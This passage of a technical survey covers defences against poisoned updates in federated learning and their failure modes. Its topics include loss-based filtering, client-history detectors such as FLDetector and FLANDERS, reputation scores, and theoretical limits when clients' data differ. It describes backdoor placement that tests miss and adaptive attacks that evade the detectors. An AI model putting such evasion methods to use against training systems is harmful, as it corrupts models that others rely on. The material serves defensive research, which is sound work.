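Cao and colleagues also proved a limit on the final error that holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum and that the reference data and every client's data come from the same distribution. The limit contains a factor of about $\sqrt{d/n_0}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n_0$ the number of reference examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples this factor is about 100, so the guarantee is weak for large models even when its assumptions hold.

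### Testing whether the loss falls

The server can also apply an update and measure how the loss on its reference data changes. In 2019, Fang and colleagues tried this as a defence against their own attacks. For each client, the server calculates the global model with and without that client's update and compares the two losses. It then removes the updates that raise the loss most and combines the rest with an ordinary aggregation rule.

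They used 100 reference images of digits and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and assumed that the server knew how many were malicious. Against the attack designed for the trimmed mean, combining the test with that rule reduced the error rate from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. Combined with Krum, the test reduced the error rate only from 72% to 58%, probably because Krum selects a single update. If many malicious updates are nearly identical, Krum can select another when one is removed, so no single update appears to do any harm.

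Fang and colleagues also tried measuring the error rate instead of the loss. With the median, this raised the error from 19% to 25% because the server removed honest updates. With only 100 images, the error rate changes in steps of one percentage point, which is probably too coarse to detect the effect of one client among 100.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, scored each update on its own. If $L_0$ is the loss on a few reference examples, the score is

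$$s_k = L_0(w_t) - L_0(w_t + \Delta_k) - \lambda\,\|\Delta_k\|^2$$

The first two terms measure how far the loss falls. The last term, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, penalises large updates, because a small harmful update does less damage. The server discards a fixed number of updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The number discarded must be at least the number of malicious clients.

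In the 2018 experiments on colour photographs, 8 or 12 of 20 clients were faulty, and the server used four reference examples per round. When 12 clients reversed their gradients, Zeno was the only rule tested that did not fail completely. The server drew new examples each round after the updates arrived, so that clients could not tailor their updates to them. The server therefore needs many more than four trusted examples in total.

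*FedVal* (2023) avoids having to guess the number of malicious clients. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, gave every client a weight based on how well its model handles each class $c$ in the reference data:

$$S_k = \sum_c \left[\max\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\bar L_c}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1\,(\bar L_c - L_{c,k})}{D_c} + 3s_1\right]$$

Here $L_{c,k}$ is the loss of client $k$'s model on class $c$, $\bar L_c$ is the average over all clients, $\bar L$ is the average over all classes, and $D_c$ measures how much the losses vary. The constants $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how strongly differences count. A client gets more weight when its model does better than average, especially on classes where most clients' models do badly. The term $3s_1$ gives an average client a positive score.

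About 10 reference examples per class were enough in these tests. FedVal still trained a usable model when 80% of clients were malicious, whereas Multi-Krum and loss-based rejection failed at 40%. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that, because FedVal compares clients with their average, one malicious client could send a terrible model to raise the average loss and make milder attacks by other clients look good.

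*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by their loss on trusted data. The method needs one honest client besides the server, but no estimate of the number of attackers. It outperformed Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on three image datasets, against false labels, reversed updates and random noise. These attacks are fairly crude, so the result is weaker evidence than a test against an attacker who knows the method. Gauntlet also relies on a fall in loss to score strangers' contributions to a language model.

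### When the reference data are biased or incomplete

Xie and colleagues formally state the necessary assumption that the expected loss on the reference data equals the loss on all clients' combined data. They also tested Zeno on clients with different data, but in those tests the server held the entire training dataset. That is possible when a company distributes its own data to volunteers' computers, but not in federated learning.

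Cao and colleagues measured what happens when this assumption fails. They kept the reference dataset at 100 examples and drew a growing share of them from a single class. For colour photographs in ten classes, the error rates were:

| Share of reference data from one class | No attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
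| 80% | 90% | 90% |

When 60% of the reference examples come from one class, the other nine classes still have four or five examples each, and the model works almost normally until someone attacks it. On three of the six datasets, at least one attack at this level of bias raised the error rate to about 90%, which is no better than guessing. A server that judges its reference data by the model's accuracy when it is not under attack could therefore miss the problem.

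Mouri and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2026 on a dataset of purchases, where greater bias in the reference data lowered accuracy and made attacks more damaging. They then used a low bias, with 10% of the examples from one class, in all their other tests of FLTrust. FLTrust's good results in such comparisons therefore depend on suitable reference data.

Representative data can have gaps too. If 2% of all messages are in Finnish, a random sample of 100 messages has a 13% chance of containing none. The server could deliberately include Finnish messages, but only if it knows that some clients write in Finnish.

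When the reference data do cover a rare group, they can protect honest clients that other defences would exclude. Valadi and colleagues tested this with photographs by removing two of the ten classes from 70% of the clients. Under most rules, accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero. With FedVal, the model learned them because the reference data contained all ten classes in equal numbers, and the clients that held the rare classes scored well on them. On handwritten characters, accuracy for lower-case letters was 53% with FedVal, compared with 32% with plain averaging. FedVal could not have given clients any weight for recognising lower-case letters if the reference data had contained none.

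### Backdoors outside the reference data

A loss test cannot detect a change that affects only inputs missing from the reference data. Suppose a spam filter multiplies the count of each word by a weight and adds up the results. If a rare word appears in none of the reference emails, its count in them is always zero, so changing its weight does not change the loss. An attacker can therefore set that weight to make any email containing the word pass as legitimate.

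The argument applies to neural networks as well. If two updates $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ lead to models that give the same output for every reference example, then

$$L_0(w_t + \Delta) = L_0(w_t + \Delta')$$

Two updates can score the same on the server's reference data even if one contains a perfect backdoor and the other doesn't. Only a separate check, such as Zeno's penalty on the size of an update, could distinguish them. Adding more reference data helps only if the data happen to include the backdoor's trigger.

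FLTrust compares whole updates, so such a change affects the score, but only slightly. Suppose an update has an honest part that matches the server's direction and a backdoor part at right angles to it, half as long. Its cosine similarity to the server's update is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, compared with 1 for the honest part alone. Honest clients with slightly different data could easily score lower. Valadi and colleagues also cite research from 2022 in which attacks on a few key parameters got past defences based on cosine similarity.

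Even so, FLTrust did well against the one backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues tried. The attackers trained on images with a hidden mark and multiplied their updates by the number of clients. The backdoor worked on at most 3% of marked inputs. Much of this success came from FLTrust's rescaling of the updates, and the attack designed against FLTrust aimed only to reduce overall accuracy. The experiments therefore don't show how well FLTrust would stop a backdoor whose designer knew about the defence.

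FedVal's backdoor test is also inconclusive. Malicious clients labelled horses as deer, and FedVal stopped the attack almost completely, but its reference data included ordinary horses with correct labels. The test would have been harder if the attack had targeted only horses with an unusual marking.

### Letting clients test the model

Clients together hold far more varied data than the server. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses these data to test each new global model. Ten randomly chosen clients receive the model along with about 20 recent ones that passed the test. Each client measures how the error rate for each class on its own data changes from one model to the next. If the newest change is unusual compared with earlier ones, the client votes to reject the model. If enough clients vote to reject it, typically five, the server returns to the previous model.

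The clients that test the model never inspect individual updates, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. It can also detect a backdoor when no tester has an example of the trigger. In the 2020 experiments, one malicious client tried to make a photograph classifier label cars with striped backgrounds as birds. None of the testers had such pictures, but the attack also changed the model's errors on ordinary pictures.

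With the history set to 20 models, the testers caught every attack of this kind and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server testing alone also caught every attack, but it rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. The advantage of using clients was clearer when the attacker adjusted its update until the model passed the test on the attacker's own data. The server alone then missed a third of the attacks in two of three set-ups. Clients alone missed 11% in one set-up, and clients and server together missed none. The attacker cannot check for side effects in other people's data, so it can remove only those it sees in its own.

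The method has to be tuned to the task. On handwritten characters, every attack succeeded when the history contained 10 models instead of 20. Sending 20 past models also required about 200 MB per selected client, which Andreina and colleagues expected compression to reduce to 20 MB.

Malicious testers can vote falsely, and honest ones may lack the data to notice a problem. Andreina and colleagues found that, in the worst case, half of the honest testers misjudged a model. If three of ten testers were malicious, three or four of the seven honest ones would still notice the attack. If four were malicious, only three of the six honest ones would notice, and the attackers could outvote them.

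Side effects are a less reliable sign of an attack than the backdoor itself. In these experiments, the attacker replaced a nearly finished model in a single round, which caused an abrupt change. A backdoor built up slowly would change the error rates less each time, and each accepted model would become part of the standard for judging the next.

Rejecting a whole round gives attackers another way to do harm. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each round samples 10 clients. About two thirds of rounds will include at least one malicious client. If every malicious client sends an obviously harmful update, the testers will correctly reject all of those rounds. With secure aggregation, the server cannot identify the clients responsible.

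### Generating the test data

Recent systems try to avoid using real reference data. In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), each client splits its neural network in two. The first layers, which turn an image into a list of features, stay on the client's device. The client sends the server the remaining layers, which classify those features, and a generator that turns random noise into artificial features for a chosen class.

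The server averages the clients' generators and uses the result to produce artificial features with known labels. It then scores each client's classifier on its accuracy on these features and on the average difference between its predictions and those of the other clients' classifiers. The server discards classifiers that are very inaccurate or unusually different, and weights the rest by accuracy.

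Wang, Pan and Yao tested the system with ten clients, one to three of them malicious, on three image collections. The attacks aimed only to lower accuracy and normally began after 20 clean rounds. With IID data, accuracy stayed at about 95% on digits, 84% on clothing and 52% to 56% on colour photographs. With uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$), it was 90% to 92% on digits, 76% to 78% on clothing and 48% to 53% on photographs. Under one of the attacks, accuracy on digits fell below 10% with GAN-Filter, an older system that generates test data with the help of the global model.

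FedFG does not need trusted data, but it has to trust the participants instead. Malicious clients contribute to the averaged generator before the server filters anyone out, so they can influence the data the server uses to judge them. When attacks began in the first round, FedFG failed in one case, on unevenly divided digits with 30% malicious clients. Comparing predictions also brings back the assumption that most clients are honest and similar. Artificial features could represent classes missing from a server's own collection, but a generator trained to imitate ordinary examples is unlikely to produce an attacker's secret trigger. The experiments did not include any backdoors.

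## Following each client over many rounds

When the same clients return round after round, the server can record each client's updates and check whether the latest one fits the earlier ones. In principle, this needs no reference data, and an honest client can differ from all the others as long as it does so consistently.

### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced the method that later papers most often test. An honest client trains on much the same data in every round, so its update should change only because the global model has changed. The server predicts the new update from the old one:

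$$\hat\Delta_k^{t} = \Delta_k^{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $H_t$ describes how updates respond to a change in the model. An exact calculation would require the clients' data, so the server estimates $H_t$ from how the global model and the updates have changed together in recent rounds. It uses the same matrix for every client. Detection then has four steps:

1. The server measures the distance between each client's predicted update and the one it actually sent.
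2. It divides each client's error by the total error of all clients in that round, and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds. This average is the client's suspicion score.
3. It runs a statistical test to see whether the scores form more than one group.
4. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training without it.

Suppose three clients of equal weight, A, B and C, train a model with one parameter, which starts at 2.0. The best value is 3.0 for B's data and 1.0 for C's. Each honest update covers half the distance to the client's best value, apart from small random errors, so $H = -0.5$. A is malicious and makes up its updates. The average update moves the parameter to 2.2 in round 1 and 2.5 in round 2.

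| Client | Sent, round 1 | Predicted, round 2 | Sent, round 2 | Predicted, round 3 | Sent, round 3 | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, malicious | +0.60 | +0.50 | +1.05 | +0.90 | +0.45 | 90.8% |
| B, honest | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.25 | 3.7% |
| C, honest | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.72 | −0.75 | 5.5% |

A's errors were 0.55 and 0.45, while B and C were never off by more than 0.03, so the server removes A. A rule that compares clients with one another would probably have flagged C in round 1, when A's and B's updates were close together and C's was further away.

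The paper proves that honest clients should on average score lower than malicious ones, but only for IID data.

### An attacker that sends what the server expects

A malicious client can estimate the update the server will predict for it, because it knows its own last update and receives the global model. Khan and colleagues used this in 2025 to design an adaptive attack on FLDetector. Each malicious client sends the predicted update plus a harmful change about as large as the average prediction error. By default, their attacker also knows the honest clients' updates, which a real attacker usually would not.

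With 20% malicious clients, the results were:

| Dataset | Malicious clients missed, one gradient step per round | Honest clients removed | Malicious clients missed, longer local training | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Clothing | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| Colour photographs | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Handwritten characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

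In the digit test with one gradient step per round, FLDetector removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%. Khan and colleagues also tried smaller shares of malicious clients. Across all 32 combinations of settings, FLDetector caught every malicious client in two and none in 20.

These figures measure how well the defence detects attackers, not how much damage the attackers do. An attacker that has to stay this close to the prediction can do less harm per round than one that ignores it.

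FLDetector made no mistakes on digits and clothing without the adaptive attack, but in the same test on handwritten characters from 300 different writers, it missed every malicious client. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to the greater distance between honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because FLDetector compares each client with its own past. The shared matrix $H_t$ is probably part of the problem. If C's updates respond twice as strongly to changes in the model as B's do, no single matrix can predict both.

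*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also retested FLDetector and reports that it often failed to identify malicious clients when data were non-IID. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detection methods often flag honest clients, especially when backdoor and untargeted attacks occur together.

### A client's own past or the global model

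Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, looked for signs that a client is really training. Their system, attestedFL, applies three checks, and a client has to pass all of them:

- The distance between the client's local model and the global model has to shrink fast enough.
- The client's successive local models have to point in increasingly similar directions. The server measures their cosine similarity, using only the output layer.
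- The local model's error on a small validation set held by the server must not keep rising. A client that merely stops improving still passes.

The distance check compares a client with the global model, whereas the checks on direction and error compare it with its own past. When honest clients differ, the distance check can therefore make one of them look suspicious. In round 3 of the example, the local model of C, the honest client, is at 1.75, which is 0.75 away from the global model. A's is at 2.95, only 0.45 away, so C looks more suspicious than A by this measure.

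Further training does not bring C's local model closer to the global one. If the server removes A, the parameter settles at 2.0, halfway between the values that suit B and C. B then sends +0.5 and C sends −0.5 in every round. Comparing each client with its own past would not flag B or C, because neither has changed.

However, a malicious client can be consistent too. If A trains as if 9.0 were its best value, its updates follow the same formula as B's, and the server predicts them just as accurately. A client that trains correctly on poisoned data behaves in much the same way. Al Mallah and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried a targeted attack on a digit recogniser. The distance check improved accuracy by only 1% because the attackers were training towards a fixed goal, although the other two checks did better.

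In 2021, Al Mallah and colleagues tested attestedFL on smartphone trip data from ten people in Montréal. The model had to infer the means of transport. One or two clients began an untargeted attack partway through training. Each of the three checks alone raised accuracy by 41% to 45% on average compared with the undefended model, and all three together raised it by 50%. Successive models from an honest client had a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 1, while the attacker's values were scattered between 0 and 1.

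In the study's other tests, on digits and colour photographs, every client had the same training data, so the tests cannot show how often the distance check would exclude an honest client with unusual data. The rule for that check is also unclear, because clients below a threshold are excluded according to the text, but only those clients are accepted according to the formula.

### Forecasting all clients together

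Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, treated the clients' local models as a time series, as a forecaster might treat the temperatures at several weather stations. Their filter, FLANDERS, arranges the models from one round in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one column per client, and predicts the next matrix from the last:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

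The matrix $A$ captures how parameters influence one another, and $B$ captures how clients do. The server fits both to recent rounds, then measures how far each client's actual model is from its forecast. It keeps a chosen number of clients with the smallest errors and combines their models with any aggregation rule. Before the next forecast, it replaces each rejected model with an earlier one from the same client or with the global model, so that poisoned values do not distort it.

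If a client did not take part in the previous round, the server has no forecast for it and instead measures the distance between the client's model and the global model. It therefore judges newcomers by the measure that most penalises unusual data.

The newer version of the paper, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, reports tests on four image collections with 100 clients, all taking part in each of 50 rounds, and moderately uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$). With 20% malicious clients, FLANDERS identified every malicious client and no honest ones under three of four attacks. Against the attack by Fang and colleagues, it found only 13% of the malicious clients on the digit and clothing images, which is worse than guessing.

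FLANDERS made no mistakes when 80% of clients were malicious. It raised the accuracy of plain averaging on digits from 11–21% to 75–84%. Few other defences work at all with so many attackers.

In every reported test of FLANDERS, the number of clients the server flagged matched the number of malicious ones. That suggests the researchers set the number of clients to keep with the true count in mind, although they present FLANDERS as a method that does not need this information.

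Gabrielli and colleagues also tested an attacker that runs the same forecast as FLANDERS and sends the predicted values instead of a trained model. FLANDERS monitors only 500 randomly chosen parameters, to save computation. When the attacker had to guess which ones, adding the filter to plain averaging made little difference to accuracy. When the attacker knew them, the filter lowered accuracy from 78% to 65% on digits and from 25% to 10% on colour photographs. The forged models matched the forecast better than honest ones did, so the server kept them and discarded honest clients.

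### Reputation scores that fade

A simpler kind of record condenses each client's past into a single number. Let $q_k^t$ be a score between 0 and 1 for client $k$'s latest contribution, from whichever test the server uses. A common rule for the client's reputation $r_k$ is a moving average:

$$r_k^{t} = \gamma\, r_k^{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, q_k^{t}$$

The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the longer a client's earlier rounds continue to influence the server. *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market* (2023) uses almost the same formula, but with two separately chosen weights.

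*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) sets $\gamma$ to 0.9 and scores updates by their direction and size. In its simulation, 20% of clients began reversing their gradients in round 10. These attackers' reputations fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients' stayed above 0.85. Some attackers regained part of their reputation around rounds 40 to 50, when they sent honest updates for a while.

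The moving average rises as quickly as it falls, although the paper credits it with preventing a rapid recovery. A client that scores 0 in 12 consecutive rounds drops from 1.0 to 0.28, and ten perfect rounds bring it back to 0.75. A client that attacks in every fourth round can stay near 0.75 indefinitely.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) makes trust slower to regain than to lose. Every client starts with a reputation of 1, which determines how likely the server is to select it. If the model's error rises too much after a round, the server multiplies the reputation of every client that took part by a penalty factor below 1. After a good round, it multiplies by a factor slightly above 1. With factors of 0.5 and 1.05, for example, a client would need 15 good rounds to make up for one bad round.

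This rule needs only a list of participants and the result of the round, so the server does not have to inspect individual updates. But honest clients lose reputation whenever they share a round with an attacker. They can regain it if attackers are rare, but if most rounds include one, honest clients' reputations will fall too.

*FLARE* (2025) gives each client a single score based on how consistent its update is with a fading average of its earlier ones and how far it deviates from the other clients' updates in the same round. Frequent participation and steady response times also raise the score, which puts honest clients with poor connections at a disadvantage.

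### Clients that the server rarely sees again

In cross-device training, the clients are devices such as phones, which seldom return for another round. FLDetector needs each client's update from the previous round, so Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device training and did not test it in that setting.

In the earlier example of 1,000 rounds with 1,000 of ten million phones in each, only about one phone in 200 takes part more than once. The chance that a phone in the current round also took part in the previous one is 1 in 10,000, so in nine rounds out of ten the server would have no updates to predict. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend FLANDERS for small groups of organisations. With thousands of clients or more, most have no recent history, and FLANDERS works much like Multi-Krum.

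Even frequent participants can escape their record if they can freely create new identities. An attacker whose reputation has dropped to 0.1 can register again and return to 1 under a rule that starts everyone there. Starting newcomers at zero removes this incentive but also shuts out honest newcomers.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a design for training without a central server, distinguishes a newcomer from a client with a mixed record. It counts each client's good outcomes, $a$, and bad outcomes, $b$, and lets both counts fade over time. Reputation is $a/(a+b)$ and uncertainty is $1/(a+b)$. If a newcomer starts with one of each, its reputation and uncertainty are both 0.5. A client with ten of each has the same reputation but an uncertainty of 0.05. A system can therefore limit a newcomer's influence until the newcomer has built up a record, although an attacker with enough patience or enough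 identities can build up records too.

Hospitals are easier to judge by their past behaviour, because a hospital that its partners have expelled cannot simply rejoin under another name. But the partners have to give up secure aggregation or replace it with something weaker, because FLDetector, attestedFL and FLANDERS all require access to individual updates.

### Clients that change

A long record can mislead the server about a client that behaves well at first and attacks later, perhaps because someone has hacked it. If FLDetector averages over ten rounds, the first malicious update makes up only a tenth of the score, so a subtle attack may go unnoticed for several rounds. If the server then restarts training, it loses everything the honest clients have contributed.

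In the Montréal experiment, attacks began after 30, 130 or 190 passes through the data. The undefended model recovered better from the early attacks than from the late ones. Al Mallah and colleagues also tested clients that pretended to be honest for a fixed number of rounds and clients that switched roles at random. With only the error check active, attestedFL still improved accuracy by 7% to 67%, depending on the dataset and the attack.

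Gabrielli and colleagues went further and chose new attackers at random in every round. FLDetector then did no better than chance. When 20% of clients were malicious, about 20% of those it flagged were malicious. The test was a hard one for FLDetector, which looks for clients that misbehave repeatedly, but it shows that a suspicion score built over many rounds is little help in detecting a client that someone has just taken over.

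Honest clients can also change abruptly. Suppose C is a hospital that replaces its scanner before round 3, so its best value moves from 1.0 to 2.6. The server predicts an update of −0.72, but C sends +0.05. The prediction error is 0.77, larger than either of A's. If C's data then stay the same, FLDetector's next prediction starts from the new update and is accurate again, but the large error stays in the average for $N$ rounds. A client whose data keep changing, such as a keyboard whose owner is learning a new language, could look suspicious for much longer.

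FLANDERS could keep rejecting the hospital's models after a one-off change. If it rejects the new model, it may put the old one back into the record and base the next forecast on that, so the hospital would look just as unusual in the following round. A person could resolve this by asking the hospital whether it has bought new equipment, which is feasible with ten partners but not with a million phones.

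### Storing the records

FLDetector stores only the latest update from each client, a few recent changes to the global model and the list of past errors. With 100 clients and a small digit-recognition network, this comes to a few hundred megabytes. Using the same network, Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB for FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model after training, because they stored every client's update from 1,000 rounds. They suggest that this storage requirement also applies to any defence that uses past updates, which is too pessimistic for FLDetector.

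Storing even one update per client can take a lot of memory when the model is large. A model with a billion parameters takes 4 GB at 32 bits per parameter, so the latest updates from 100 clients would take 400 GB. Al Mallah and colleagues report that some early versions of attestedFL ran out of memory. The final version keeps only the previous model from each client and a short list of recent measurements. These defences can also add a lot of computing time. With 50 clients on the digit task, attestedFL made each round take roughly 2.8 times as long. The computation FLANDERS needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters it monitors, so it samples only 500.

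## Why these defences fail when clients hold different data

Most defences against poisoned updates treat unusual contributions as suspicious. Krum and FLAME favour updates that lie close to the others, FLTrust favours those that point the same way as the server's own, and attestedFL rejects clients whose local models stay far from the global one. They all rely on the premise that an honest client's local model lies close to the global model. If $\Delta$ is the combined update and the server's learning rate is 1, then after a round

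$$w_k - w_{t+1} = \Delta_k - \Delta$$

A local model is therefore close to the new global model exactly when the client's update is close to the combined update. Under the premise, every honest client's update is within some distance $r$ of the combined update, so any client whose update is further away must be malicious.

That conclusion depends on choosing $r$ well. If clients hold similar data, a small $r$ includes all the honest ones and limits what attackers can do. If their data differ, a small $r$ excludes honest clients and a large one admits harmful updates. Krum and the median have no explicit $r$, but they face the same problem because they follow the updates closest to the majority.

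### Two camps of honest clients

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), by the same researchers who proposed centred clipping, examines what happens when there is no compact majority to follow. In one example, each client holds either +1 or −1, and the two groups are nearly equal in size.

Suppose 11 honest clients send −1 and 10 send +1. The average is −1/21, or about −0.05. Krum must select one update, and it selects −1 because the clients that sent −1 have more neighbours at distance zero. The median and the geometric median also return −1. If one client switches from −1 to +1, the average moves only to +0.05, but all three rules jump to +1. One malicious client among 21 could therefore decide the result without sending an unusual value.

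The correct answer, close to 0, resembles no client's update. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that when clients' data differ, no single client represents the whole dataset, so a rule cannot work by selecting the most representative client.

Theorists measure this weakness with a robustness coefficient, $\kappa$. If $F$ is the result of an aggregation rule, $H$ the set of honest clients and $\bar\Delta$ the average of their updates, the rule has coefficient $\kappa$ if it always satisfies

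$$\|F-\bar\Delta\|^2 \le \kappa\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\|\Delta_k-\bar\Delta\|^2$$

The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between honest updates and their average. In the example, that average squared distance is almost 1 and the median's squared error is 0.91, so the median's $\kappa$ is at least 0.9. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues note in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that the median's $\kappa$ stays on the order of 1 even when few clients are malicious. The trimmed mean's $\kappa$ shrinks proportionally as the server allows for a smaller share of malicious clients.

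### Rare digits lost without an attack

To see how much this matters in training, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only honest clients. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and gave each client a block of equal size. As a result, about half of the clients held only the most common digit, and about an eighth of the clients together held all the examples of the seven rarest.

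| Rule | Accuracy with IID data | Accuracy with unbalanced, sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

The test images had the same imbalance as the training images. The three most common digits made up about 88% of them, so a model could reach 88% accuracy without recognising any of the other seven. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits, which means they failed almost completely on most of the classes even where overall accuracy was 80% or 90%.

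Larger batches would not have solved the problem, because they reduce only the random differences between clients with the same kind of data. A client that holds only sevens will still send an update computed from sevens.

Centred clipping did as well as averaging because it keeps a contribution from every client. The clipping radius in these experiments was 10, and honest gradients had roughly similar norms. If no update exceeds the radius, centred clipping gives the plain average, which may explain why the two scored almost the same. The result doesn't show that a radius small enough to stop an attacker would also have preserved the rare digits.

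### Malicious clients that copy an honest one

An attacker can create an imbalance even if the data have none. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. These clients first observe training for about one pass through the data to find the direction in which honest updates differ most, then copy a client whose updates lie far out in that direction.

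In the test, 20 honest clients shared a balanced set of digits, sorted so that each client held little more than one kind. Five malicious clients copied the contributions of one of them. A filter cannot remove the copies by content without also removing the original. Training was much shorter than in the previous experiment, which lowered all the scores.

| Rule | Accuracy with IID data | Accuracy with sorted data |
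|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Copying made little difference with plain averaging because it only raised one honest client's share of the result from 1/20 to 6/25. It harmed Krum most because each of the six identical updates has five neighbours at distance zero, an advantage no other honest client's update has.

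Krum can favour attackers even when they don't copy anyone. In another test with sorted digits, two of 20 clients trained on false labels, and Krum selected one of those two almost every time. The malicious clients had images of all ten digits, whereas each honest client had images of only one or two. Krum probably chose the malicious updates because, although wrong, they lay nearer the middle than the honest ones did.

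### Two situations that look the same to the server

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every aggregation rule must make some error when honest clients differ, so a better rule cannot fully prevent these failures. The proof compares two possible situations in which the server receives identical information.

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with one parameter. The best value is 0 for the first nine hospitals' data, and the tenth hospital's updates indicate a best value of 10. The argument then runs as follows:

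1. In one situation, all ten hospitals are honest and the tenth has unusual patients. The best value for the honest hospitals together is 1.
2. In the other, the tenth hospital is malicious and has invented its data. The best value for the nine honest hospitals is 0.
3. The tenth hospital sends the same updates in both situations, and so do the other nine. The server therefore has to produce the same model.
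4. If the server settles on 0, it is wrong by 1 in the first situation. If it settles on 1, it is wrong by 1 in the second. The best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

In the general version, a fraction $\delta$ of the clients send the odd updates. Let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, and let $\mu$ measure how sharply the loss curves. The best values in the two situations then lie $\zeta\sqrt{\delta}/\mu$ apart. A model halfway between them has an excess loss of

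$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\zeta\sqrt{\delta}}{2\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{8\mu}$$

In at least one of the two situations, no method can avoid an error proportional to the share of malicious clients multiplied by the dissimilarity of the honest ones, so the error disappears only if either is zero.

More rounds of training do not help, because the server could not tell the two situations apart even if it received each client's complete loss function. A record of past behaviour does not help either, since the tenth hospital is equally consistent in both. The server needs information that differs between them, such as trusted scans from the same kind of patients or findings from a visit to the hospital.

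Karimireddy and colleagues also found methods whose error is of the same order as this limit. Better aggregation rules can therefore reduce the constant factor but cannot, in general, remove the error.

### How many malicious clients training can withstand

The proof above assumes that honest clients' gradients differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the model's parameters are. Allouah and colleagues point out that even simple prediction tasks can violate this assumption. Suppose a spam filter has a weight $\theta$ for a word that appears in one client's emails but never in another's. The first client's gradient for that weight might be $\theta$, but the second's is always 0. Their average is $\theta/2$, and the average squared distance from it is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does.

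They therefore used a measure with two parts, $G$ and $B$. If $\nabla L_k$ is client $k$'s gradient and $\nabla L_H$ the average over the honest clients, then for every model

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\|\nabla L_k-\nabla L_H\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H\|^2$$

$G$ limits how much honest clients disagree at the parameters that minimise their average loss, where $\nabla L_H$ is zero. $B$ limits how fast their disagreement grows as the parameters move away from that point. For the two spam-filter clients, $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

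Researchers had previously put the breakdown point, the share of malicious clients at which no method can guarantee a useful model, at one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that it is lower when $B$ is above zero:

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Here $f$ is the number of malicious clients and $n$ is the total number of clients. Training can withstand a malicious fraction $f/n$ of less than a third when $B = 1$, and less than a sixth when $B = 2$.

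This happens because many honest clients may have no data that bear on a particular question. Suppose a spam filter has 100 clients, and a certain word never occurs in the emails of 60 of them. Another 20 clients send updates that would bring the word's weight to 0, and the last 20 send updates that would bring it to 50. Even given that 20 clients may be malicious, the server cannot identify which group they are in. Malicious clients are only a fifth of the total, but half of those whose updates bear on this word. They can also replace 50 with any other number, so the possible error has no limit. In this example $B^2 = 3$, and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly one fifth.

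Below the breakdown point, the excess loss that every method has to accept in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f}$$

With 10 malicious clients in 100 and $B = 1$, the second factor is 10 / (100 − 20 − 10) = 10/70, or 0.143. The table gives it for other values as well:

| $B$ | Breakdown point | Factor for 10 malicious clients in 100 | Factor for 16 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
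| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.143 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 4 |

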